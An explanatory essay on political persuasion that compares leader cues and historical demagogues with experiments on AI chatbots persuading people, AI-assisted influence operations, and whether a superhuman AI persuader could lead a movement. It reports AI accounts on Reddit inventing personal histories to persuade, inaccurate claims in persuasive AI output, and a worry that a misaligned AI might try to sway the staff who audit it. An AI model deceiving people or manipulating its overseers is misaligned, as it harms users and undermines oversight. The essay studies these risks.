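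Taking an unpopular position did not seem to hurt the legislators. In 2014, voters who had disagreed with the position in their letter rated the legislator no lower than similar voters whose letter took no position. The data rule out an average drop of more than about 3% of the rating scale.

Personal loyalty can't explain much of this, because only 20% of the voters whose 2014 letter stated no position had heard of their legislator. The legislators also chose not to mention their party. Broockman and Butler suggest that voters may have assumed an elected official knew more about the issue than they did. Each letter also described the legislator's ties to the community, which may have earned some trust. In Weber's terms, deferring to a stranger because she holds office is closer to accepting legal authority than to following a charismatic leader.

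In WashU's *Politicians have power to change voters' minds, study shows* (2014), Butler said he would expect larger effects for more prominent officials, such as the president. That seems likely among a president's supporters. But a president, unlike most little-known legislators, also has opponents who may reject a policy because he supports it.

### Whether arguments still work on loyal followers

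A leader could protect a policy from criticism just by endorsing it if loyalty stopped his supporters from considering arguments against it. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) tested whether this happens in *Partisans’ receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, using 24 policy issues and 48 messages. In September 2021 they surveyed more than 5,000 Republicans who had voted for Trump and Democrats who had voted for Joe Biden. For each issue, people saw their leader's position, a message arguing against it, both, or neither.

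In MIT IDE's *Have we become too partisan to be swayed?*, Tappin and Rand describe one of the messages, in which some Trump voters read that waterboarding suspected terrorists rarely produces reliable intelligence. Some of these voters also learned that Trump had endorsed such techniques.

The logic of the test is easier to see as an equation.

A = a + c × Cue + m × Message + k × (Cue × Message)

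A is how much someone agrees with the leader's position. Cue and Message are each 1 if the person saw it and 0 if not. Suppose the cue alone raises agreement by 6 points and the message alone lowers it by 4. If people weigh the two separately, seeing both should raise agreement by 2 points, and k is 0. If the cue makes them ignore the message, seeing both should raise it by 6, and k is 4.

The results fit the first case. The messages moved people about as much whether or not they knew their leader disagreed, and this held across issues and demographic groups. Brailey and Kelly, in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, reanalyzed the data and confirmed the finding.

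Still, the leader's position often had a larger effect than the opposing arguments. In those cases, someone who saw both would end up closer to the leader than someone who saw neither. Participants also saw the arguments in the survey itself. Outside a survey, a leader's most loyal followers may never come across them, or may hear them only from sources they distrust.

Information about a policy can also reduce a leader's influence. NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* summarizes an experiment in which such information weakened the effect of party cues, but getting people to think harder did not. This fits the finding that people who knew little about politics were among the most likely to follow Trump.

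### Trump and the vaccines

COVID-19 vaccination is the best-known issue on which many of Trump's supporters did not follow him. His administration had paid to speed up vaccine development, and he took credit for the vaccines. Yet by October 2021 only 62% of Republicans were vaccinated, compared with 91% of Democrats (Larsen, Ryan and colleagues, 2023, *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues*).

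Part of the explanation may be that Republicans heard little from Trump in favor of the vaccines and much from others against them. *The role of non–COVID-specific and COVID-specific factors in predicting a shift* notes that Trump did not publicize his own vaccination in January 2021. Larsen and colleagues add that he did little to promote the vaccines after leaving office, while other Republican leaders often played down the disease and repeated false claims about the vaccines' dangers. Barber and Pope cite earlier research which found that a party's cues had less effect when signals from within the party conflicted.

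Even a clear endorsement from Trump had mixed effects. For *Endorsements vs. information* (2025), Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues asked almost 15,000 Americans in October 2020, before any Covid-19 vaccine was available, whether they would take one that was free, safe and effective. Telling people that Trump endorsed the vaccine made strong Republicans somewhat more willing to take it and Democrats less willing. Overall, willingness fell by 9.2 points (95% range 4.1 to 14.3). An endorsement from Anthony Fauci, the government's leading infectious disease expert, raised willingness by 5.5 points, with no clear difference between the parties.

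By the spring of 2021, none of the eight endorsements Baxter-King and colleagues tested, including Trump's, raised average willingness to get the vaccine among people who had not yet had it. This survey is not directly comparable with the earlier one, because many of the people who were easiest to persuade had already been vaccinated by then. Pink, Chu and colleagues (2022) found, however, that endorsements from Republican leaders increased Republicans' intentions to get vaccinated (*Elite party cues increase vaccination intentions among Republicans*).

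Larsen and colleagues measured vaccinations rather than intentions to get vaccinated. In October 2021 they spent almost $100,000 on a 27-second YouTube advertisement that showed Trump recommending the vaccine in Fox News interviews. It reached about six million people in 1,014 counties, which they had chosen at random from a larger group of Trump-leaning counties.

The advertisement led to an estimated 103 extra vaccinations in the average county, or about 104,000 in all. That would be about 1.7% of the people who saw it. But the 95% range for the average county is about −52 to +257, so the true effect could be zero.

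The advertisement's estimated effect was smaller in the counties with the most Trump voters, though it should have been largest there if the advertisement worked through loyalty to Trump. Perhaps people in those counties who were still unvaccinated had firmer views, or neighbors who would have disapproved of vaccination. County totals can't show whether the people who responded were Trump's supporters.

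### What a leader's word depends on

A Republican who adopts a liberal policy just because she is told that Trump supports it has been converted, at least on that policy. Few of the speeches and broadcasts studied so far have clearly converted anyone. But the change depends on loyalty she already had, so it can't explain how Trump won that loyalty. Germany's Catholic priests also mainly swayed the votes of people who already listened to them.

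The letters from legislators suggest that holding office can partly make up for a lack of loyal followers, but a demagogue who is still trying to win power has neither office nor loyal followers. Cues are more useful to him once he has a following, because they let him change his policies without losing it. Even then, his followers may trust someone else more, as many of Coughlin's listeners trusted Roosevelt.

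Evidence is mixed on whether leaders have the most influence on issues people care least about. The pattern holds for Trump's liberal positions but apparently not for his conservative ones. Nor does an unfamiliar issue guarantee a large effect. *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* tested messages about reflecting sunlight to cool the planet, a subject most people have probably thought little about. People's support was only about 0.4 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10 when the message came from someone in their own party instead of the other one. These messengers were not party leaders, though, and a president might have had a larger effect.

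Vaccination differed from most of these issues because it required people to act and to accept what some saw as a personal risk. A survey respondent can change her answer on tariffs to match her party leader's position without giving anything up.

Lenz's work also suggests that if voters care more about performance than policy, a leader who seems successful can change his policies fairly freely, but he may lose that freedom once he seems to be failing.

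## How AI persuaders compare with skilled people

Leaders' endorsements work mainly on people who already trust them. An AI chatbot talking to a stranger has no such loyalty to draw on, so it has to persuade with what it writes. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies of models that are now out of date and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between AI and people. Newer models have been more persuasive than people.

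The best evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments in Britain with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or a leading AI model for about 14 minutes, and rated the policy again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something nonpolitical.

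The human persuaders had good reason to try hard because the best in most groups won prizes of up to £1,000. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters also chose the ten policies. The table shows how far each group moved opinions compared with the control group, in points on the 100-point scale.

| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect | AI's lead |
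|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | About 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Topics a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours, with an AI coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

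AI moved opinions by about 13 points, roughly one and a half times as much as the elite debaters did. The coaching tool let debaters practice against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They improved afterward, but by so little that it could be chance. The last row compares the coached debaters with AI in the second experiment only. Measured the same way, AI's lead before coaching was 6.0 points. Even the best individual human persuader had an estimated effect 4 points below AI's.

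Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking with humans, depending on the group. This looks more like conversion than almost anything in the evidence on speeches and broadcasts. But someone who moves from just below the middle of the scale to just above it counts as much as someone who reverses a firm opinion. Participants also gave their new ratings minutes after the conversation.

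AI led on all ten policies and in 45 of the 49 subgroups of participants that Hackenburg and colleagues examined. In short text conversations with strangers about policy, AI is therefore already more persuasive than the best people anyone has tested against it.

### Why AI won

The elite debaters wrote an average of 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while AI wrote 294 words in under a second. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the AI models write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters. These limited models were about as persuasive as the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points (95% range −1.7 to 1.6).

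AI's lead therefore seems to have come more from how much and how fast it could write than from choosing better words or understanding people better. The limits on length and speed cut its factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the human and AI groups, those that made more claims persuaded more, and AI had no clear advantage after adjusting for the number of claims. The experiment changed length and speed together, so it can't show which mattered more. Even the limited AI was more than an ordinary persuader, since it matched some of the world's best debaters after they had trained against it.

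The tie also suggests that AI's lead might shrink in spoken debates, though these experiments did not test speech. The debaters typed about 34 words a minute and could not paste in prepared text or start a reply while waiting for their partner's. People speak several times faster than the debaters typed, and an AI that speaks aloud has to go slowly enough for listeners to follow.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and larger study, also pointed to the importance of information. In it, 19 AI models talked with 76,977 people about 707 political issues. The table shows how many points different changes added to AI's effect on a 100-point scale.

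| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, similar in size but trained differently by its developer | 3.5 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in the initial training | 1.6 |
| Tailoring to the individual | 0.4 |

Tailoring messages to individuals added little, though many people had feared it would be AI's main means of persuasion. Combining the best model, instructions and training would shift opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among people who disagreed at first.

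About 30% of that combination's claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The falsehoods were probably a by-product of making so many claims, because telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive. In the 2026 experiments, participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

*Just the Facts* (2026), a newer study, complicates the idea that volume explains everything. It tested AI conversations meant to weaken belief in conspiracy theories. Removing the facts and counterarguments greatly reduced the effect, but cutting the AI's side of the conversation from 1,226 words to 588 made no detectable difference. Even 588 words is more than the limited AI's 350 or so, so both results could be right. Perhaps an AI needs a certain number of facts, and more add little beyond that. People may also react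 differently to facts about conspiracies than to arguments about policy.

### AI against campaign advertisements

Most political persuasion does not come from champion debaters, so advertisements are a more realistic comparison. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people. In its first experiment, AI conversations raised the share of people who supported in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video of a human advocate. AI conversations raised opposition to a higher minimum wage by 13.6 points, compared with 5.9 for an advertisement. The second comparison is weaker, because the advertisement's figure comes from an earlier study and was adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants.

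The videos lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while the typical conversation had seven turns and 614 words from the chatbot. Part of AI's lead may therefore come from people spending more time with it. That is an advantage when people are willing to do so, but it does not mean that AI would make a better 30-second advertisement.

Chen and colleagues also found no overall benefit from telling models to use information. The instruction made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT less so. Opinions changed most in conversations where the model urged people to take some action, though models may have done this more with people who were already changing their minds.

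AI seems to be less persuasive in one-way formats such as speeches and broadcasts. In the 2025 experiments, the written messages had roughly two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, found that texts by GPT-4, a much older model, persuaded readers no more than neutral texts did. An AI that addressed millions of people with the same words, as Coughlin did, would lose some of its persuasive power.

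AI may also be less able to change which politician people support than to change their opinions on policy. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment in which a chatbot favoring Kamala Harris, the 2024 Democratic presidential candidate, moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her. That is well below the effects on policy opinions, although the experiments differ in other ways.

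### How long the effects last

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% range 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not clearly different from zero. AI's lead of 1.5 points was still detectable.

Effects measured sooner after a conversation are larger. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) tested conversations in which an AI encouraged people to recognize the limits of their knowledge, and found no fading in their effect after two weeks. That experiment had 400 participants, including a control group. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human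 moral values* (2026) also found an effect after two weeks, but with only about 50 people. These studies covered different subjects, so they do not show a single rate of decline, but they suggest that a conversation's effect can last for weeks and mostly disappears within a year.

Fading of the persuasive effect would matter less in the last days of a campaign. It may have mattered less in April 1932, when people voted within a week of hearing Hitler speak. Repeated conversations might also sustain the effect. Many people already talk to chatbots often, so whether repetition does this is probably the most important gap in the evidence on durability.

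### From opinions to actions

AI can also get people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which AI models asked British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, giving their names and email addresses. A conversation about the petition raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

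AI changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the cause, and it increased signing mainly among people who already had. In the terms used for human demagogues, AI could both convert and activate, but it mostly did so with different people. Giving information was among the best ways to change opinions, but of the eight strategies tested in the second experiment, it produced the smallest increase in signatures (16.2 points). A strategy that combined all the others produced the largest (23.7 points).

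In the last of the experiments with skilled persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, more than three times the canvassers' 6.6 pence. AI was clearly more effective, but the exact ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could have been between 1.5 and 11.6 pence. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave.

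These actions cost people very little. In its real fundraising for the charity, the same firm had collected about £36 per donor.

### What a demagogue has to do as well

The participants in these experiments were paid to talk, whereas a demagogue first has to get people to listen. In the 2026 American midterm elections, some campaigns had AI chatbots text voters, but only 1.7% of the voters one campaign targeted replied (Tadepalli, 2026, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, citing CBS News, *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*). If everyone who replied had moved by 12.9 points, the average opinion among all the targeted voters would have moved by only about 0.2 points.

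AI persuasion offers a useful saving over traditional campaigning, but not a dramatic one. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, reports an estimate of $48 to $75 per persuaded voter for AI, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning.

Tadepalli goes further and argues that AI persuasion doesn't work in the real world. He points out that Republicans paid for about 90% of AI-generated advertising in the midterms, yet Democrats did better than the polls had predicted. This is weak evidence, because many things affect an election and seeing an AI-generated advertisement is different from talking with an AI. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch 2026) describes a counterexample, in which researchers secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds.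 The accounts did better than about 98% of human users. The AI invented personal histories, including being a rape victim, and the forum's members were unusually willing to listen, though nobody had paid them to.

Participants in the experiments also heard only one side, for a few minutes, and nobody contradicted the persuader. In an election, a demagogue's rivals would attack an AI's false claims and could use equally good AI themselves. The two sides' efforts might largely cancel out, as those of the well-funded campaigns in Lazarsfeld's Erie County study may have done. AI's lead over human debaters would matter most if only one side had it.

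Finally, followers have to act together, often at some risk. Signing a petition or giving away part of a £1 bonus doesn't depend on what anyone else does, but joining a banned march or a strike does. A rally shows people that thousands of others have been persuaded too, which a private conversation can't do. Other AI agents might imitate part of that effect. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), an experiment with 480 people in Japan, participants tended to follow when they saw another AI agent being persuaded. But seeing one agent persuaded is very different from seeing a crowd. None of these experiments asked people to join a movement, stay in it after a defeat, or risk losing their job or being arrested for it.

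## Whether a superhuman AI persuader would need crises, grievances and organizations

Beating champion debaters in a text conversation is very different from leading a movement. Hitler, Mussolini, Coughlin and Long all depended on circumstances that their speeches had not created. Much of the disagreement about AI persuasion is over whether a superhuman persuader would need such circumstances too.

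### The argument for a limit

Even very gifted speakers failed when conditions were against them. Hitler's party did badly in the 1928 election, and Coughlin's presidential candidate did badly in 1936, even though the country was in a depression and Coughlin had a huge radio audience. An AI somewhat more persuasive than either man might face the same obstacles.

Societies also adapt, because people, unlike a computer program that stays vulnerable until an engineer fixes it, notice when someone has fooled them, warn others and change the rules. *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (2025) places groups of coordinated AI agents in a long line of technologies, from the printing press to social media, that changed who could influence the public. Coughlin rose while radio was new, and broadcasters eventually adopted a rule that kept him off the air. But they did so eight years after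 CBS dropped him, and AI is changing much faster than radio did.

Rivals also counter persuasion. Hitler's visits clearly gained him votes only in the 1932 runoff, when his opponent did not campaign.

Natural selection may also have left AI less room to surpass humans at persuasion than at mathematics, because persuading others has probably helped humans survive and reproduce for far longer. The experiments with debaters partly fit this idea, since AI's lead seems to have come from its speed and volume of output, which the body limits in humans.

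Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) summarizes a talk in which the programmer Maciej Cegłowski argued that intelligence is not a single quantity that can be increased, and that even Stephen Hawking could not have talked a cat into a carrier. The economist Bryan Caplan has said that no intelligence could find ten words that would make him take his own life. Both skeptics may be right, but a demagogue doesn't need that kind of power. Hitler never won a majority in a free election, and many of the people he won over already wanted some of what he offered.

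### The argument for danger

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist could imagine an AI as good at founding a cult as L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology, but doubted that it could create a "super-cult" that would attract even people who would normally never join a cult. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied that the burden of proof should fall on anyone who thinks the most extreme case so far is also the limit. He pointed out that absolute zero is hundreds of degrees colder than a winter day in Athens, which Socrates might have thought was as cold as anything could get.

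Alexander also thought Hubbard was the wrong benchmark. He ranked Hitler higher, who joined a party of 55 members and, by Alexander's account, became dictator of Germany in about ten years. Alexander argued that racism and discontent are common, but there has been only one Hitler. Purely as a founder of movements, he ranked Muhammad higher still, who began by converting his own family and ended up ruling Arabia. Alexander worried about a persuader one level above Muhammad.

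Alexander's point about the burden of proof is good, and AI has already passed the best human performance in text conversations. His examples are less convincing. A rare outcome can come from a rare combination of circumstances as easily as from a rare talent, and Hitler had the same talent in 1928, when few Germans voted for his party. By Alexander's account, Muhammad returned to his home city at the head of an army, so persuasion alone does not explain his success.

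Some people who write about AI risk make a more modest argument. Human leaders such as Hitler took over countries without superhuman abilities, so an AI that was only slightly better might do the same through human allies. Lenin failed for years until the First World War gave him an opportunity, and an AI could also wait for a crisis. If it supported several ambitious people at once, it would need less luck than any one of them.

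A missing condition may indeed only delay a persuader, but this argument relies mainly on examples of people who succeeded. Far more people have wanted to rule a country than have done so, and Hugenberg failed in the same depression that helped Hitler. Human allies also have their own aims. Papen helped make Hitler chancellor because he expected to control him, and an AI that helped an ambitious politician into office could lose control of that politician in the same way.

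The general arguments are largely inconclusive, so a more useful question is which of the demagogues' advantages an AI could find, supply for itself or do without.

### Grievances

An AI would have little trouble finding grievances. Nazi campaigners had to find out what bothered a town, whereas people tell chatbots about their debts, jobs and neighbors without being asked. Propagandists can also take grievances from public debate. In June 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI disclosed a Chinese operation that used ChatGPT to write posts about tariffs, AI policy and data centers. OpenAI found that the operation had tried to exploit worries about energy prices and the local effects of data centers. Ben Nimmo, who wrote OpenAI's report, said in a CyberScoop article that the operation had joined "a genuine and pre-existing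 domestic debate".

Supplying a grievance is harder, because a persuader can tell people whom to blame for a depression but can't easily cause one by talking. Nazi newspapers, for example, blamed Jakob Goldschmidt for the banking crisis. AI might cause a crisis by putting many people out of work, but that would not clearly help an AI persuader, since AI would be the obvious target of the anger. A human demagogue who campaigned against AI might benefit more.

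It is less clear whether AI could do without grievances. AI won over many people who had opposed a policy, so it may depend less than the Hamburg marches did on people who already agree with it. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among people who agreed less with the policy at the start (8.7 points at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 at the 75th), though people who already agreed had less room to move. But these were opinions on single policies. The chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved Trump voters much less, and joining a movement is a bigger step than changing an opinion about a policy or a candidate.

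Conversation might also reduce backlash. A march or a broadcast gives everyone the same message, including people it will offend, while a chatbot can respond to the objections each person raises. This is unproven, because the experiments mostly report average effects, which can hide people who moved the other way. Since tailoring messages to individuals added little, any advantage probably comes more from answering people's questions than from having a profile of them.

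### Reach

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) divide persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. They concluded that chatbots probably did not yet pose a substantial threat to democracy, partly because conventional campaigning was much easier to scale up. Newer models are more persuasive than the ones they tested, but the low reply rate to AI text messages in the 2026 midterms suggests that getting people to receive a message is still a problem.

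The companies that run popular chatbots already have an audience. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, sometimes about politics. Slanted answers would reach these people without anyone having to recruit them. But the company would have to want the slant or fail to notice it, and users could compare the answers with a competitor's. Outside propagandists can't reach this audience just by opening an account, because an account doesn't let them talk to other users.

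OpenAI rates recent influence campaigns by outsiders on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts. Few get above 1 or 2, according to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (Johnson, 2026). The table lists two clusters of activity from the June 2026 disclosure and two operations described in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published that October.

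| Campaign | Main route to an audience | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese, "Tech and Tariffs" | Fake accounts on one platform | 1 |
| Chinese, on data centers | Fake accounts posing as Americans | 2 |
| Iranian, "Bogus Bylines" | Articles that fake journalists placed with real outlets | 4 |
| Russian, "Dark Clark" | A research center with real employees, plus forged recordings and documents | 5 |

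The campaigns that relied on their own accounts mostly drew little engagement. OpenAI found that most of the "Tech and Tariffs" posts got little or no visible response. An earlier campaign, "Newstop Africa", used an AI newsreader in its videos. By August 2025 its main X account had 172 followers, and OpenAI could find no post with more than four retweets. Its 50 YouTube videos did better, with about 255,000 views in total, but there was no sign that anyone had cited or reshared them.

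The two higher-rated campaigns reached audiences that other people had already built. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and got almost 100 articles published or syndicated in about a dozen outlets. One outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). The operators also posted batches of AI-written comments on social media, but these attracted few likes, views or replies.

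The Russian operation aimed mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. During protests in Bolivia in May, it released a fake recording in which an employee of the state water company said the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The government denied it. The operation did not create the protests, and the rumor would probably have seemed less believable without them.

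A high rating shows that a claim spread, not that people believed it, and officials may deny a rumor that hardly anyone believes. DiResta (2026) says in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can improve the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that it remains unclear whether these campaigns affect public opinion. OpenAI can also report only the operations it catches, and a more successful one might be better hidden. Still, in these cases AI made content easier to produce but did not draw people's attention to it. OpenAI thought the Russian and Iranian operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age".

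### Organization

The Nazis trained thousands of local speakers, and Coughlin's movement suffered because he would not build anything similar. An AI could instead run many copies of itself to answer members' letters and prepare local campaigns at any hour. None of the copies would quit in a quarrel with headquarters, as Long's organizer in St. Louis did.

Propagandists already use AI for office work. Huo (2026) reports in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that Russian operatives used ChatGPT to update their bosses. DiResta writes that Iranian state propagandists used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns and plan the Supreme Leader's funeral.

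Copies of a chatbot can't march through Hamburg or guard a meeting hall, however. The Russian operation used ChatGPT but also hired people in Latin America, who seem to have produced most of the research center's original content. Its internal reports discussed wages, hiring and firing. OpenAI believes these employees didn't know they were working for Russians. This supports the claim that a hidden organizer can work through people who don't know who it is, but in this case the organizer was a group of humans with money to pay them.

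People also join movements for what they can get, such as the state jobs Long handed out. An AI has no jobs or social standing of its own to offer, but one that worked for a party or a government could help distribute that organization's rewards.

An organization that depends on one company's AI also has an unusual weakness, because the company can cut off its AI staff by closing its accounts. By contrast, when Bavaria banned Hitler from speaking, his party still had its branches and its other speakers. Operators who run a model on their own computers avoid this weakness.

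### Elite partners

Hitler became chancellor through a bargain among a few men, and an AI might likewise need to persuade only a few officials. It would not need to be eloquent, because an official who had received good advice from it for years might accept a bad recommendation without checking it, as he might from a trusted human adviser.

Rulers have always had advisers with their own agendas, and democracies have mostly survived them, partly because a ruler can ask someone else. That protection weakens if the same AI summarizes an official's reading and helps his other advisers write their memos, because their seemingly separate opinions may then come from one source. This seems a more realistic danger than an AI that can talk anyone into anything, but nobody has measured how large it is. An experiment in which strangers chat about policy for 14 minutes is weak evidence about an official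 who relies on the same system every day.

Some propagandists are already interested in officials. The Regulatory Review describes leaked documents from the Chinese company GoLaxy about a system of AI-generated personas that would profile people psychologically and tailor messages to them. One dossier indicated that the system had targeted 117 members of the U.S. Congress. Targeting politicians is much easier than persuading them, and the documents are not evidence that anyone changed a vote.

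Hackenburg and colleagues raise a related concern that an AI with goals its developers did not intend might try to influence the judgment of the staff who audit it. These auditors would be few, like Hindenburg's circle, and would spend a lot of time with the system.

An AI would still lack much of what moved Hindenburg. Papen had his affection and could offer himself as vice-chancellor. An AI can't hold a cabinet post, so it would need someone like Papen to make such a deal, and that person could then decide he no longer needed the AI.

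### Group membership and distrust of machines

Distrust of machines may offer people little protection from an AI persuader, even though people tend to follow leaders who seem to be "one of us" and a machine is an obvious outsider. In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. It told some people that it was human and others that it was an AI. The overall effect was 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and the difference between the two groups was 0.00 points (standard error 0.033). Five weeks later there was still no clear difference.

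People who accept a machine's arguments about tuition may not accept it as a leader. Members of a nationalist movement would probably object to taking orders from a chatbot, however good its facts were. Some users have become emotionally attached to particular chatbots, but these individual attachments don't make them a group that will act together.

An AI could get around the problem by working through a human. The Russian operation presented an invented woman, Mia Clark, as the head of its research center. A real politician would be more useful, because he could appear in public and share his followers' background. He would be the demagogue, and the AI would do the work of a very capable staff. This is probably the easiest way for AI to have a large political effect, and it doesn't require an AI with ambitions of its own.

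### Successes to point to

Hitler's popularity in office depended on successes he could take credit for, and AI could have real successes of its own. If a system diagnoses someone's illness or saves their business, that person has a reason to trust it that a campaign speech couldn't provide.

That trust may not carry over to politics. Someone can rely on a chatbot for her taxes and ignore its views on immigration, as she might with a good accountant. Companies and politicians will also claim the credit for what AI achieves. If several competing systems are about equally useful, none of them can present itself as the country's savior. Trust that rests on success is also fragile, and Germans' trust in Hitler fell after the defeat at Stalingrad.

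### What an equal opponent changes

An invented example shows how reach, persuasion and backlash combine. Suppose 10 million people will vote in a two-party election, and each party starts with half of them. One party's net gain is

G = R × (0.5 × f − 0.5 × b)

R is the number of people the party's campaign reaches, half of whom support the other party. f is the persuasion rate among that half, and b is the share of the party's own supporters who switch to the other party because of the message. An equally matched rival party has the same R, f and b.

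| Campaign | People reached | f | b | Won over | Driven away | Net gain, no opponent | Net gain, equal opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast | 4,000,000 | 5% | 4% | 100,000 | 80,000 | 20,000 | 0 |
| AI conversations, small reach | 200,000 | 15% | 1% | 15,000 | 1,000 | 14,000 | 0 |
| AI conversations, large reach | 4,000,000 | 15% | 1% | 300,000 | 20,000 | 280,000 | 0 |

With small reach, AI gains fewer votes than the broadcast despite being three times as persuasive. With the same reach as the broadcast, it gains 14 times as many.

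An equal opponent cancels the gain, and a slightly weaker one cancels most of it. If the other party's AI also reaches 4 million people but has a persuasion rate of 12%, it wins back 220,000 votes and leaves the first party ahead by a net 60,000. Unequal reach makes a bigger difference. If the second party's AI is just as persuasive but reaches only 1 million people, it wins back 70,000 votes, and the first party keeps 210,000.

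The example assumes that the two campaigns' effects simply add up, that those effects don't fade before election day, and that the parties start out even. If one party began well behind, equal campaigns would help it somewhat, because it would have more opponents to win over and fewer supporters to lose. The example also covers only votes. An opposing AI helps less when one side is persuading a single official in private, because the other side may not know about it.

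### Who controls access

Hackenburg and colleagues note the concern that access to the most powerful AI could decide contests that now depend on people's motivation and skill. The example suggests why that would matter, and why giving rival parties access to similar systems would offer some protection, though both sides could still mislead people.

Developers can refuse to serve propagandists, but one company's refusal may send them elsewhere, as CBS's did with Coughlin. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that state propaganda institutions misused Claude between December 2025 and August 2026, so ChatGPT is not their only option. OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, but the Russian operators hid their location. Companies can make it harder to get around these restrictions by sharing what they find, as Anthropic says it does with other companies and the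 authorities.

Some safeguards don't depend on detecting AI. The Iranian articles needed editors to publish them, and those editors could have stopped them by checking that a new contributor was a real person. The Russian research center needed staff and a plausible front, so journalists and job applicants could have asked who was paying for it.

For chatbots with huge audiences, outside testers could check whether the answers favor one side and publish what they find. Officials who rely on AI could get important advice from people and systems that don't share a source, and keep records that others can examine. Requiring more people to agree before anyone gains emergency powers would also help. In January 1933 Papen had to persuade only President Hindenburg and those around him to appoint Hitler chancellor, and an AI would not have needed a mass movement to do the same.
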